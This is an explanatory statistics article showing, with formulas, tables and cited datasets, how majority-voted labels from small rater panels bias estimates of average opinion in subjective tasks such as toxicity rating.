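# How majority voting biases estimates of average opinion from subjective ratings

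## Subjective ratings, majority labels and population means

Three people read the same online comment and judge whether it is toxic. Two say no, one says yes, and the dataset records "not toxic". This method, called majority voting, is common in machine learning, which uses people's judgements to train and test models. It gives each comment a single label and discards the dissenting answer.

The dropped answer matters when somebody later uses the dataset to estimate average opinion. Toxicity is largely a matter of opinion, so the person who said yes may have made no mistake, and many others might have said the same. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, argue that majority voting moves an estimate away from the population's average opinion because the discarded answers always come from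 people whose view was less popular within their panel. The error they describe is a bias, so collecting more comments does not remove it. Their argument applies only to some questions and purposes.

### Terms

An *item* is anything that people rate, such as the comment, a chatbot's reply or an image. The three people are *raters*, whom many authors call annotators. Their number is the *panel size*, K, so here K = 3.

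A dataset builder can store the panel's answers in two ways. The *soft label* records the proportion of raters who gave each answer, here one third "toxic" and two thirds "not toxic". The *majority label* records only the most common answer, here "not toxic". Majority voting discards the one "toxic" answer, which is a *minority rating* because it differs from the majority label.

The panel is meant to represent a population, such as all adult users of the site. The comment's *positive share*, p, is the fraction of that population who would call it toxic if everyone rated it. Nobody observes p directly, but suppose it is 0.35. The share of toxic votes in a random panel of three can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it never equals 0.35, but its average over many random panels would approach 0.35. In practice, researchers draw panels from a *rater pool*, such as the workers on a crowdsourcing platform,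 who may not resemble the population.

For a whole dataset, the *population mean* is the average of the positive shares over all items, or the average numerical rating where the scale has more than two points. The *majority rate* is the fraction of items whose majority label is positive. The two can differ widely. If every panel in a dataset split as this one did, the population mean for "toxic" would be one third and the majority rate would be zero.

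### Two pictures of disagreement

One explanation for the rater who said yes is that the comment either is toxic or is not, and somebody got it wrong. This is the right way to think about some tasks. As *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) points out, a tumour is either present in a scan or absent, however much the radiologists differ. Statisticians have modelled rating this way since 1979, when Dawid and Skene gave each rater a table showing the probability of reporting each answer, given the true one. Majority voting is a related but cruder method. According to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build text datasets, it assumes that all raters are equally reliable and err at random. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reasons that if nearly everyone agrees, the few dissenters were probably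 not paying attention. This reasoning is convincing where the truth is clear.

The other view treats the three answers as a very small opinion poll. *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning* (Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan, 2020) regards each item's ratings as a sample of the opinions of a population, whose members may disagree without anyone being wrong. The truth about the comment is then the distribution of those opinions. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a post that may be "dehumanizing". If 60% of raters judge it so, it is somewhat dehumanizing, and if 90% do, it is very dehumanizing, a difference that a yes-or-no label cannot show.

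Narimanzadeh and colleagues give a simple model of how such disagreement can arise without error. They describe an item by a long list of observable features X₁, X₂ and so on (the number of swear words, for instance), and give each rater a personal set of weights ω₁, ω₂ and so on. The toxicity that a rater perceives is

θ = X₁ω₁ + X₂ω₂ + …

and the rater answers "toxic" if θ exceeds a personal threshold. Two raters can therefore differ because one cares more about profanity, or because they perceive the same strength and draw the line in different places. In this model the positive share p is the fraction of people whose θ lies above their own threshold. Narimanzadeh and colleagues take a slightly different target, the population's mean θ, which is a graded strength and not a share of yes answers. Discarding ratings is a problem for both.

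Which picture fits depends partly on what the researcher asks. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which invites raters to give their own views, from prescriptive annotation, which tells them to apply a written policy. They tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts on which an earlier panel of three had split 2–1, exactly the situation of the comment above. Sixty raters, in three random groups of 20, judged all the posts:

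| Question put to the group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition only) | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. This does not show that the labels produced under the guidelines are the true ones, because the second group reported what a policy implies, while the first reported their own feelings. The third row is perhaps the most informative about existing datasets. Those raters were asked a question worded as if it had a factual answer, but they disagreed about as much as the raters who were asked for their feelings, and on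 much the same posts.

Even with detailed guidelines, raters may often disagree. Haber and colleagues (2023) trained 14 raters to apply an extensive written scheme to 15,000 online comments, with three raters per comment. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reprints their account as a model of thorough reporting. According to that account, all three raters agreed on whether a comment was an attack in only 49.4% of cases. The rest split 2–1, so keeping only the majority labels would discard about 7,600 of the 45,000 ratings, or one in six.

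When one rater disagrees with the rest of a panel, we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether that rater was careless or held a different opinion. Röttger and colleagues concede that descriptive annotation has no ready way to separate the two, and most real datasets surely contain both. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data annotation, and call it a fallacy to treat human disagreement as technical noise. That is too strong for tumour labels, but it seems largely right for ratings of toxicity, offensiveness or humour, where the discarded ratings carry information about the population.

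### Three things one may want to know

People who accept that the ratings are opinions can still want different things from them. Suppose there are four comments, where B is the comment from the opening example, and the site removes any comment that at least 30% of its users would find toxic.

| Comment | Positive share p | Most common opinion | Does the site remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | not toxic | no |
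| B | 0.35 | not toxic | yes |
| C | 0.45 | not toxic | yes |
| D | 0.75 | toxic | yes |
| All four | mean 0.40 | toxic for 0.25 of comments | removes 0.75 of comments |

The average opinion is 0.40, meaning that a randomly chosen user has a 40% chance of finding a randomly chosen comment toxic. The most common opinion, or *modal response*, is "toxic" for one comment in four. Under the 30% rule, the decision is "remove" for three in four. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 30% rule is only an example. Another site might set its threshold at half, which would make the decision follow the modal response, or it might apply a written policy regardless of what its users think.

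The majority label and the population mean are easy to confuse. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) identifies an assumption behind aggregation, that the majority label captures the view of the "average human annotator". The majority label is the most common answer, though "average" suggests a mean. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the US Supreme Court made "the average person, applying contemporary community standards" the judge of obscenity. Narimanzadeh and colleagues cite the case to support using the population mean as the ground truth for subjective questions, but the phrase would fit the most common opinion about as well. Their choice also depends on their stated assumption that opinions about an item cluster around one peak. If a population divides into two camps, the mean may describe nobody's view, though it still gives the correct share of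 yes answers to a yes-or-no question.

An estimate's *bias* is its expected value (the average result over many repetitions of the same study) minus the true value, which here is the average opinion. Its *variance* measures how widely the results scatter across those repetitions. Rating more comments reduces the variance but not the bias. With very large panels, the majority rate for comments like these four would be 0.25. This is exactly the share of comments that most people would rate positive, but it is 0.15 below the population mean. In general, the gap depends on how the comments' positive shares are spread around one half.

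Several figures quoted about AI systems and online platforms are population means, even when they aren't described that way. The rate of harmful outputs from a chatbot is one when "harmful" is a matter of judgement. The items are replies, and each reply's positive share is the fraction of people who would find it harmful. The prevalence of hate speech on a platform has the same form. A win rate, the fraction of comparisons in which people prefer one model's reply to another's, is also a population mean. Each item is a pair of replies, and "prefers model A" is the positive rating. If 55% of people prefer model A on a pair, that pair adds 0.55 to the sum behind the mean and 1 to the sum behind the majority rate. Resnick and colleagues similarly define a classifier's usefulness on subjective tasks as its expected score against a randomly chosen rater.

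### Why panels are small and majority labels common

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that panels usually have one to five raters per item, both because rating budgets are limited and because most researchers have assumed that a handful of raters is enough to find the single correct answer. Using so few makes sense if disagreement is error, but not if it is opinion. Of the 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse that Röttger and colleagues survey, seven have about three raters per item or at most three, and two have five. Resnick and colleagues mention a larger panel, with ten raters per item, in an evaluation of the Perspective API, a service that scores comments for toxicity.

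With a fixed budget, money spent on a second rating of one comment could have bought a first rating of another. Evidence on which is better is mixed. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating a set of documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. But in simulations in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible for the same total number of ratings. The first result comes from data with only three ratings per item, so it is weak evidence about large panels. Both results concern the reliability of comparisons between systems, not whether an estimate of average opinion is biased.

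In the 2023 survey of text datasets, majority voting was the most common way to settle disagreements between raters. It was used in 34% of the datasets where the question arose, while another 46% had no clear account of the method. Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a wider range of work, with 2,667 rating tasks from natural language processing papers published from 2018 to 2025. Most of those tasks had no explicit step for resolving disagreement, a group that includes simple averaging and single raters. Of the 637 that did, 336 used majority voting and 14 used soft labels. These counts are approximate, because a language model extracted the entries from the papers and matched the human reference answers on this point about 80% of the time, but the gap between majority voting and soft labels is too wide for that to matter.

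Measuring opinion on each item accurately would be expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item, recruited from the population of interest. Sap and colleagues, whose work they survey, collected toxicity ratings from 641 people, but for only 15 posts.

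## Why the majority label is a biased estimate of the mean

Measuring opinion accurately on a single comment takes dozens of raters, but three ratings per comment, or even one, are enough to estimate the average over a large dataset. This works as long as the researcher averages the ratings, because the errors on individual comments tend to cancel. If the researcher first turns each comment's ratings into a majority label, the errors generally stop cancelling and the estimate is biased. For yes-or-no ratings, a short calculation gives the exact size and direction of this bias.

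### One comment and three raters

In the opening example, 35% of the population would call the comment toxic. If its raters are independent random draws from that population and give their honest opinions, each says yes with probability p = 0.35. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the expected value of one rating is p, and so is the expected value of the average of K ratings. The average is therefore unbiased for any number of raters, including one.

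The majority label is positive only if more than half of the K raters say yes. Call the probability of this g_K(p). For K = 3 there are four possible results:

| Yes answers | Probability | Probability at p = 0.35 | Average rating | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | 0.444 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | 0.239 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | p³ | 0.043 | 1 | 1 |

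Adding the last two probabilities gives

g₃(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

and subtracting the true value p gives the bias:

g₃(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

For this comment, g₃ is 0.282 and the bias is −0.068, meaning that 35% of people find the comment toxic but only 28% of random three-person panels would label it toxic.

The table also shows why the majority result is seven points too low. A majority vote changes a panel's result only if the panel splits. It lowers the result from 1/3 to 0 when one of the three answers is yes, and raises it from 2/3 to 1 when two are. These changes would cancel if both splits were equally common, but noes outnumber yeses in this population, so 44% of panels have one yes and only 24% have two. The bias is a third of that 20-point difference, or about seven points.

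The factor (2p − 1) determines the sign of the bias, which is negative when p is below one half and positive when it is above. Majority labels therefore understate how common minority opinions are and overstate how common popular ones are. The bias is zero at p = 1/2, where the two kinds of split are equally likely, and at p = 0 and p = 1, where nobody disagrees. It is largest in magnitude, about 0.096, near p = 0.21 and p = 0.79.

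Narimanzadeh and colleagues are therefore right that majority voting moves the expected estimate away from the population mean, but this doesn't happen in every panel. They say majority voting can lose up to a third of the ratings in a panel of three, with the maximum approaching half in very large panels. If p is 0.05 and one of three raters says yes, the majority label of 0 is closer to p than the average of 1/3. But these helpful cases of rounding down are not balanced by harmful cases of rounding up, so the estimate is still biased on average.

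### Larger panels

For any odd panel size, the formula is

g_K(p) = Σ C(K, j) pʲ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than K/2

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j raters out of K. For five raters this works out as

g₅(p) = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

The bias for K = 5 equals the bias for K = 3 multiplied by 1 + 3p(1 − p). That factor is greater than 1 whenever opinion is divided, so using five raters instead of three increases the bias without changing its direction. Its maximum size rises to about 0.147, at p near 0.24 and 0.76.

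| Positive share p | g₃(p) | Bias, K = 3 | g₅(p) | Bias, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.007 | −0.043 | 0.001 | −0.049 |
| 0.10 | 0.028 | −0.072 | 0.009 | −0.091 |
| 0.21 | 0.114 | −0.096 | 0.066 | −0.144 |
| 0.35 | 0.282 | −0.068 | 0.235 | −0.115 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.718 | +0.068 | 0.765 | +0.115 |
| 0.79 | 0.886 | +0.096 | 0.934 | +0.144 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | +0.072 | 0.991 | +0.091 |

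The bias has the same direction for every odd panel of three or more. Each split can be paired with its mirror image, such as two yeses out of seven with five out of seven. Majority voting rounds the first down by 2/7 and the second up by 2/7. When p is below one half, two yeses are more likely than five, and the split with fewer yeses is likewise more likely in every other pair, so on average the vote lowers the estimate.

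In the table, the bias shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, but relative to p it is largest when p is small. For small p, g₃(p) is roughly 3p², so the majority-label estimate is only about 3p times the true share. If 5% of people would object to each comment in a dataset, the estimate would be about 0.7% with three-person majorities and 0.1% with five-person majorities. Someone studying a harm that a small minority perceives would conclude that it hardly exists.

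### The same formula when raters make mistakes

This formula is well known in other fields. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, a review of models that apply physics to social behaviour, derives g₃ for a hierarchy of elections. People form random groups of three, each group elects a representative by majority, and the representatives repeat the process at the next level. A party with 43% support gets 40% of the representatives at the first level, 35% at the second and practically none by the seventh. Only shares of 0, 1/2 and 1 stay the same at every level, and these are the points where the bias is zero. A dataset builder applies the formula only once, which reduces the minority's share without eliminating it.

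*Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) restates a related version in which the outvoted member of each group adopts the majority's opinion. The new share then describes the population correctly because people have changed their minds, whereas raters keep their opinions when a dataset drops their answers.

Statisticians who treat disagreement as error also use the formula, and they want voting to push the result away from one half. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) study when a majority vote recovers true labels as well as any method could. There, p is the probability that a rater gives the correct answer. If each rater is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If instead 80% of people find a comment toxic, a majority of three labels it toxic about 90% of the time, which overestimates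 the share of people who find it toxic.

The turning point at one half also appears in experiments with real raters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured how often raters missed positive items and how often they raised false alarms as the share of positives varied. Combining more judgements reduced both kinds of error in all but the few conditions where individual error rates were already above 50%. For instance, when only 10% of items were positive, individual raters missed 51.1% of the positives on average, and voting did not help. A majority vote strengthens whichever answer is more common, whether that answer is correct, a shared mistake or an opinion.

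### Even panels and other rules

With an even number of raters, the bias depends on what happens to ties. This matters in practice. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a simple majority rule, but it also finds that datasets drawing each item's raters from a larger pool mostly assign just two per item. For two raters and p = 0.35, the possible rules give very different results:

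| If the two raters disagree | Probability of a positive label | At p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| toss a coin | p | 0.35 |
| label it positive | 2p − p² | 0.58 |
| label it negative | p² | 0.12 |

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) assumes a coin toss for ties in its theoretical model. This rule leaves no bias with two raters (K = 2). Larger panels are still biased, and four raters with a coin toss have exactly the same bias as three raters. Other tie-breaking rules can produce more bias than an ordinary majority vote. If ties among four raters count as "no", Galam's results imply that the label understates every positive share between 0 and about 0.77. A comment that divides the population equally would get a positive label only 31% of the time.

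Nine of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* drop the items on which raters disagreed. This also discards minority ratings, though it may seem more cautious than majority voting. If each rater has a 35% chance of calling a comment toxic, only 32% of three-person panels will be unanimous, and just 13.5% of those will label it "toxic".

### From one comment to a dataset

The bias of a majority rate is the average of g_K(p) − p over all items in the dataset. With three raters each, the four comments in the earlier example (positive shares 0.05, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.75, mean 0.40) have biases of −0.043, −0.068, −0.025 and +0.094. The upward bias on the fourth comment, which most raters would call toxic, offsets most of the downward bias on the other three, so the expected majority rate is 0.39.

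If the positive shares are spread symmetrically around one half, the biases cancel completely, because every item at 0.3 is matched by another at 0.7 with the opposite bias. The majority rate can therefore exactly equal the mean positive share for the dataset even when the majority label misstates the share for nearly every item.

The population mean alone does not determine the direction of the bias. Suppose nobody objects to 60% of the comments in a dataset, while 80% of people object to each of the rest. The mean is 0.32, well below one half, but the expected three-rater majority rate is 0.36. The comments nobody objects to contribute no bias, and majority voting overestimates the objection rate for the others because more than half of people object to them. Majority voting usually underestimates the mean when a dataset has many items that some people, but fewer than half, would rate positive.

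Toxicity data often look like this, although it depends on where the researcher draws the line. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people rate 107,620 comments on a five-point scale, with five raters per comment. In aggregate, they rated 53% "not toxic", 39% slightly or moderately toxic and 8% very or extremely toxic, and 85% of the comments produced some disagreement. If any degree of toxicity counts as a yes, the mean is near one half and much of the bias could cancel. If only "very" and "extremely" count, yes answers are rare and probably in the minority on most comments, so a majority vote would remove many of them. (Kumar and colleagues deliberately included more of the comments that people disagree about, so a random sample of online comments would contain less disagreement and fewer toxic ratings.)

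The amount of disagreement also limits how large the gap can be. Each 2–1 split moves the majority rate away from the average rating by at most a third of an item. In *HateDay* (2024), which measures hate speech in tweets representative of one day on Twitter, all three raters agreed on 93.4% of tweets, two agreed on another 6.4%, and all three differed on 0.2%. The majority rate for any one category therefore cannot differ from the average rating by more than about 2.3 percentage points. A gap of that size is small for a common category but could be large for a rare one. The gap also matters less here than it would in an opinion survey, because the raters were following detailed written guidelines.

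### A dataset with mostly minority objections

A *Beta distribution* is a convenient way to describe how positive shares are spread between 0 and 1. Its two parameters set its shape. Beta(1, 3) has the density 3(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0 and falls to zero at p = 1. Under this distribution, most comments draw few objections. The positive share is below 0.25 for 58% of comments and above 0.5 for only 12.5%. The mean is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

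The expected majority rate for three raters is the average of 3p² − 2p³ over the distribution. The average of p² is 0.10 and the average of p³ is 0.05, so the rate is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, or 20%. The true mean is 25%, so majority voting with three raters understates perceived toxicity by a fifth. With five raters, the expected majority rate is 17.9%. As panels grow without limit, it approaches 12.5%, the share of comments that more than half the population would call toxic. The expected average rating is 25% for any number of raters.

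The 12.5% figure is a legitimate quantity to estimate if a comment should count as toxic only when most people think it is. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, define prevalence similarly, as the share of outputs whose probability of a positive rating reaches a chosen cutoff, such as one half. But the three-rater majority rate for this dataset is 20%, so it overestimates this quantity even though it underestimates the mean.

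Real ratings can come close to this pattern. Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, had three volunteers rate each of 21,000 tweets, from a group of 42 recruited at a Brazilian university. Counting any category of offence as "toxic", their published totals give this comparison:

| Toxic ratings out of three | Beta(1, 3) | Brazilian tweets |
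|---|---|---|
| none | 50.0% | 55.9% |
| one | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| two | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| three | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| **Average rating** | **25.0%** | **24.1%** |
| **Majority rate** | **20.0%** | **21.1%** |

Only one rater chose toxic for 4,831 tweets, and only one chose non-toxic for 2,934. A majority vote drops these lone ratings, and because more of them are toxic, the estimate falls by three percentage points. The gap is smaller than in the Beta(1, 3) dataset because raters disagreed somewhat less often about the tweets. Leite and colleagues found 60% of the tweets by searching for terms likely to appear in abuse, and took the rest from posts mentioning celebrities and politicians who attract it, so none of these figures measures how toxic Brazilian Twitter is.

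They released all the individual ratings, but for their own models they labelled a tweet toxic if at least one rater did, rather than using the majority label, because they reasoned that a post that makes anyone uncomfortable deserves a flag. Under this rule, 44.1% of the tweets are toxic. If all three raters had to agree, 7.1% would be. A moderator might have good reasons to choose either rule, but both percentages are much further than the majority rate from the average opinion of 24.1%.

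### Why more comments do not help

Suppose that every comment in a dataset has a positive share of 0.3. With three raters per comment, the expected majority rate is 0.216, so the bias is −0.084. Rating n comments gives the majority rate a standard error (the typical random scatter of an estimate) of

√(0.216 × 0.784 / n)

At n = 24 this is also 0.084. With fewer comments, random scatter is the bigger problem, and a researcher might not notice the bias at all. With more comments, the scatter keeps shrinking and the bias stays where it is. The table gives typical 95% confidence intervals, centred on each estimate's expected value:

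| Comments rated | From majority labels | From the average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.051 to 0.381 | 0.194 to 0.406 |
| 100 | 0.135 to 0.297 | 0.248 to 0.352 |
| 1,000 | 0.190 to 0.242 | 0.284 to 0.316 |
| 10,000 | 0.208 to 0.224 | 0.295 to 0.305 |

Both columns use the same ratings. With 100 comments, the typical interval from majority labels just misses the true value of 0.3, and roughly half of such intervals would miss it. With 1,000 comments, almost all of them would. The usual confidence interval formula accounts only for random scatter, so a larger dataset narrows the interval without correcting the bias.

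If a researcher averages the ratings, ten comments with three ratings each bring the standard error down to 0.084. The average of those thirty ratings is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from an unlimited number of majority labels, because collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. To do better with majority labels alone, the researcher would have to correct for the bias, which requires some assumption about how the positive shares are spread.

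These standard errors assume new raters for every comment, but many datasets reuse a few people, as *HateDay* did with three raters per language or country. Their personal leanings then affect every item, and adding comments doesn't average them out, even if all the ratings are kept. Recruiting more people to share the work would reduce that error but not the bias from majority voting, which is present even when every panel is a new random sample.

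If we treat each Brazilian tweet as independent, the 95% interval around the majority rate runs from 20.5% to 21.6%. The average of the same ratings is 24.1%, far outside that interval. Labelling another 21,000 tweets the same way would narrow the interval by about 30% but leave its centre roughly the same.

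## What a small number of raters per item changes

If rating more comments does not remove the bias, the literature gives some reason to ask more people about each comment. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on disagreement between raters, gives several reasons why labels misrepresent a population. One is that when only a few people rate each item, their average is likely to be far from the population's average. Another is the bias from majority voting. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also say that small panels increase random error.

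The bias from majority voting grows with the number of raters per item, and is zero when each item has only one rater. The points above are correct, but they don't imply that having fewer raters makes this bias worse.

### One comment and a thousand comments

Suppose that 30% of the population would call a comment toxic. The table compares the majority label with the plain average of the same ratings:

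| Raters (K) | Expected majority label | Bias | Mean squared error, majority label | Mean squared error, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.216 | −0.084 | 0.176 | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.163 | −0.137 | 0.155 | 0.042 |
| unlimited | 0 | −0.300 | 0.090 | 0 |

The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between one comment's label and the true share of 0.3. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Going from one rater to five reduces the variance of the majority label from 0.210 to 0.136 and raises the squared bias from 0 to only 0.019, so the total falls. A larger panel therefore gives a better majority label for a single comment. This holds at every positive share except 0, 1/2 and 1, where the error doesn't depend on the panel size.

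The plain average of three ratings has a smaller error (0.070) than a majority label from an unlimited number of raters (0.090).

Averaging over many comments changes the ranking of panel sizes, because it divides the variance by the number of comments and leaves the bias alone. If 1,000 comments all have a positive share of 0.3, the typical errors (the square roots of the mean squared errors) are:

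| Raters per comment | One majority label | Majority rate for 1,000 comments | Average of all ratings for 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.420 | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.137 | 0.006 |
| unlimited | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |

As the number of raters increases, the results in the second column improve but those in the third get worse. This happens with far fewer than 1,000 comments. With six or more, one rating per comment estimates the population mean better than three-person majorities do, using a third as many ratings.

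The habit of using three to five raters makes more sense for getting a good label for each item than for evaluation, where people want to know how a system does across a whole dataset. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces the number to general work on machine learning, not to work on evaluation.

### Why two more raters increase the bias

Take a panel of three and add two people. The newcomers can change the majority label only if the first three split 2–1 and both newcomers side with the person who lost. At p = 0.3 there are two ways for this to happen:

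- The first three include one yes, and both newcomers say yes. The label changes from "not toxic" to "toxic", with probability 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.040.
- The first three include two yeses, and both newcomers say no. The label changes from "toxic" to "not toxic", with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.093.

The second change is more common because most people in the population would say no. The expected label therefore falls by 0.053, from 0.216 to 0.163. For any odd panel size, the same reasoning gives

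g_K₊₂(p) − g_K(p) = C(K, (K+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((K+1)/2) × (2p − 1)

where g_K(p) is, as before, the probability of a positive majority label. The last factor has the same sign at every panel size, so each additional pair of raters moves the expected label further in the same direction. At p = 0.3 the successive changes are −0.084, −0.053, −0.037 and −0.027, for panels growing from one rater to nine. They get smaller, but they eventually add up to −0.3.

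Resnick and colleagues prove the equivalent result for scoring a classifier: one random rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of its expected agreement with a randomly chosen person. Their counterexample for larger panels is a classifier that always answers "positive" on items where 60% of people would agree. Its true score is 60%, but its expected score is 64.8% against three-person majorities and 68.3% against five-person majorities, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. They suspect that people use panels because a majority of several raters is more likely than one rater to reflect what most people think. That is true of each item, but it does not make the average score more accurate.

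### When the same few people rate everything

These results assume new random raters for every comment. When a dataset reuses the same few people, their personal leanings do not average out, so having few raters does make the average less accurate.

Suppose a typical person calls 30% of the comments in a dataset toxic, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. The average of three such people has a typical error of 15/√3, or 8.7 points. With ten people the error is 4.7 points, and with 100 it is 1.5. Within one dataset this error is hard to distinguish from bias, but it is variance, because it would average out over many repetitions with newly recruited raters.

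The remedy is to recruit more raters in total, which doesn't require more raters per comment. A thousand comments with three ratings each could involve three raters or three thousand. Fleisig and colleagues note that crowdsourcing projects often don't limit how many items one person can rate, so a dataset may mostly reflect the opinions of its most prolific raters. The number of raters relative to the population hardly matters, although Fleisig and colleagues describe the problem that way. A random sample of 100 people is about as informative about a large country as about a small town.

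Having the same raters rate multiple items also affects comparisons between AI models. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated such comparisons with and without tracking each rater's behavior across items. Tracking it raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 for one metric on a dataset of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments. This is a good reason to doubt calculations that treat all ratings as independent. The numbers describe how reliably a test can tell two models apart, so they don't show that majority voting becomes less biased.

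### Labels that most people would reject

Small panels are a problem when the label of each comment matters in itself, such as when a moderator decides whether to delete it. In the example with p = 0.3, 21.6% of three-person panels label the comment "toxic", although 70% of people would disagree. This falls to 16.3% with five raters and 9.9% with nine.

When opinion is closely split, majority voting needs far more raters to find the more popular label. If 45% of people would call a comment toxic, a panel of three gives it the less popular label 43% of the time, and even a panel of 101 does so about 16% of the time.

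Labels that contradict the majority opinion in the population misreport what most people think, but they also reduce the bias in the dataset average. If 30% of people find each comment toxic (p = 0.3) and each comment has one rater, three labels in ten contradict the majority on average, which gives the correct expected average of 0.3. If a researcher corrected all of these labels, the average would fall to 0, implying that nobody finds any of the comments toxic.

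Weerasooriya and colleagues describe a typical dataset as many very small samples, each too small to represent opinion about its item. At p = 0.3, the standard error of a single comment's average rating is 0.26 with three raters, 0.10 with twenty and 0.05 with a hundred. The number of raters needed depends on what the researcher wants to know about the item. *Are we chasing ghosts?*, a 2026 study of polarised ratings, measured how far opinions about an item form opposing clusters, and found that estimates improved only slightly beyond about 20 raters per item. Korn and Welty recommend more than ten for many evaluations, but they aim to make comparisons between models reproducible, and the best split of a budget between items and raters depends on the metric.

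### Groups with nobody on the panel

If a group makes up a fraction q of the population, a random panel of K people includes none of its members with probability (1 − q)ᴷ. For a group of 10%, this is 73% with three raters and 35% with ten. A panel needs 29 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. Fleisig and colleagues worry about small panels for this reason, since the missing people may be those who understand a comment best. In the simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025), which tests a method for estimating the opinions of such groups, small panels also leave some items with no rater from the smaller group.

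The absence of a group from most panels does not bias the plain average. Suppose that everyone in the 10% group finds a certain kind of comment toxic and nobody else does, so that p = 0.1:

| Raters per comment | Panels with nobody from the group | Panels that label the comment "toxic" | Expected average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.9% | 0.10 |
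| 11 | 31.4% | 0.03% | 0.10 |

A group member on a panel of three makes up a third of it, far more than the group's share of the population. When ratings are averaged over many comments, this exactly compensates for the panels with no members. Under majority voting it does not, because one member out of three loses the vote. Larger panels are more likely to include a member of the group, but also more likely to outvote the group.

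The missing ratings still matter if the researcher wants to know which comments the group objects to. With three raters per comment, almost three quarters of the comments have no rating from a group member, so no way of combining the ratings can show whether the group objects to them. If the group makes up a smaller share of the rater pool than of the population, more comments will lack such a rating than the table shows, and even the plain average will be biased.

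### Agreement by accident

Unanimous agreement among three raters is weak evidence of a consensus. If 30% of people would call a comment toxic, a panel of three is unanimous 37% of the time, and if people are evenly divided, the panel is still unanimous 25% of the time. When all three raters say no, a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would say yes runs from 0 to 63%. The upper limit falls to 45% when five out of five say no, and to 26% when ten out of ten do.

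Knowing what other comments in the dataset are like helps narrow this down. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset from the previous section, where most comments draw few objections, half of the comments receive three noes. By Bayes' rule, an average of 1/7 of the population, or about 14%, would call these comments toxic. For the 5% of comments that receive three yeses, the average is only 4/7, or 57%. A unanimous "toxic" verdict in this dataset often comes from a population close to evenly split.

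Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, examined this kind of uncertainty in real data. Five people looked at each of 6,393 pairs of an image and a proposed label, such as "nurse" or "muffin", and said whether the label fitted, with "don't know" as a third option. For 3,487 pairs, all five said yes or all five said no. Homan and colleagues then estimated how many unanimous pairs a new set of raters would produce, under two assumptions:

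- If the proportions among the five raters are exactly those of the whole rater pool, about 3,905 pairs would be unanimous. Every 5–0 result stays 5–0, and some 4–1 results become 5–0.
- If every answer has some chance of appearing, including answers that none of the five gave, about 2,716 would be.

For small panels, the second assumption seems more realistic to me than the first, though how much probability to assign to an answer no rater gave is a matter of judgement.

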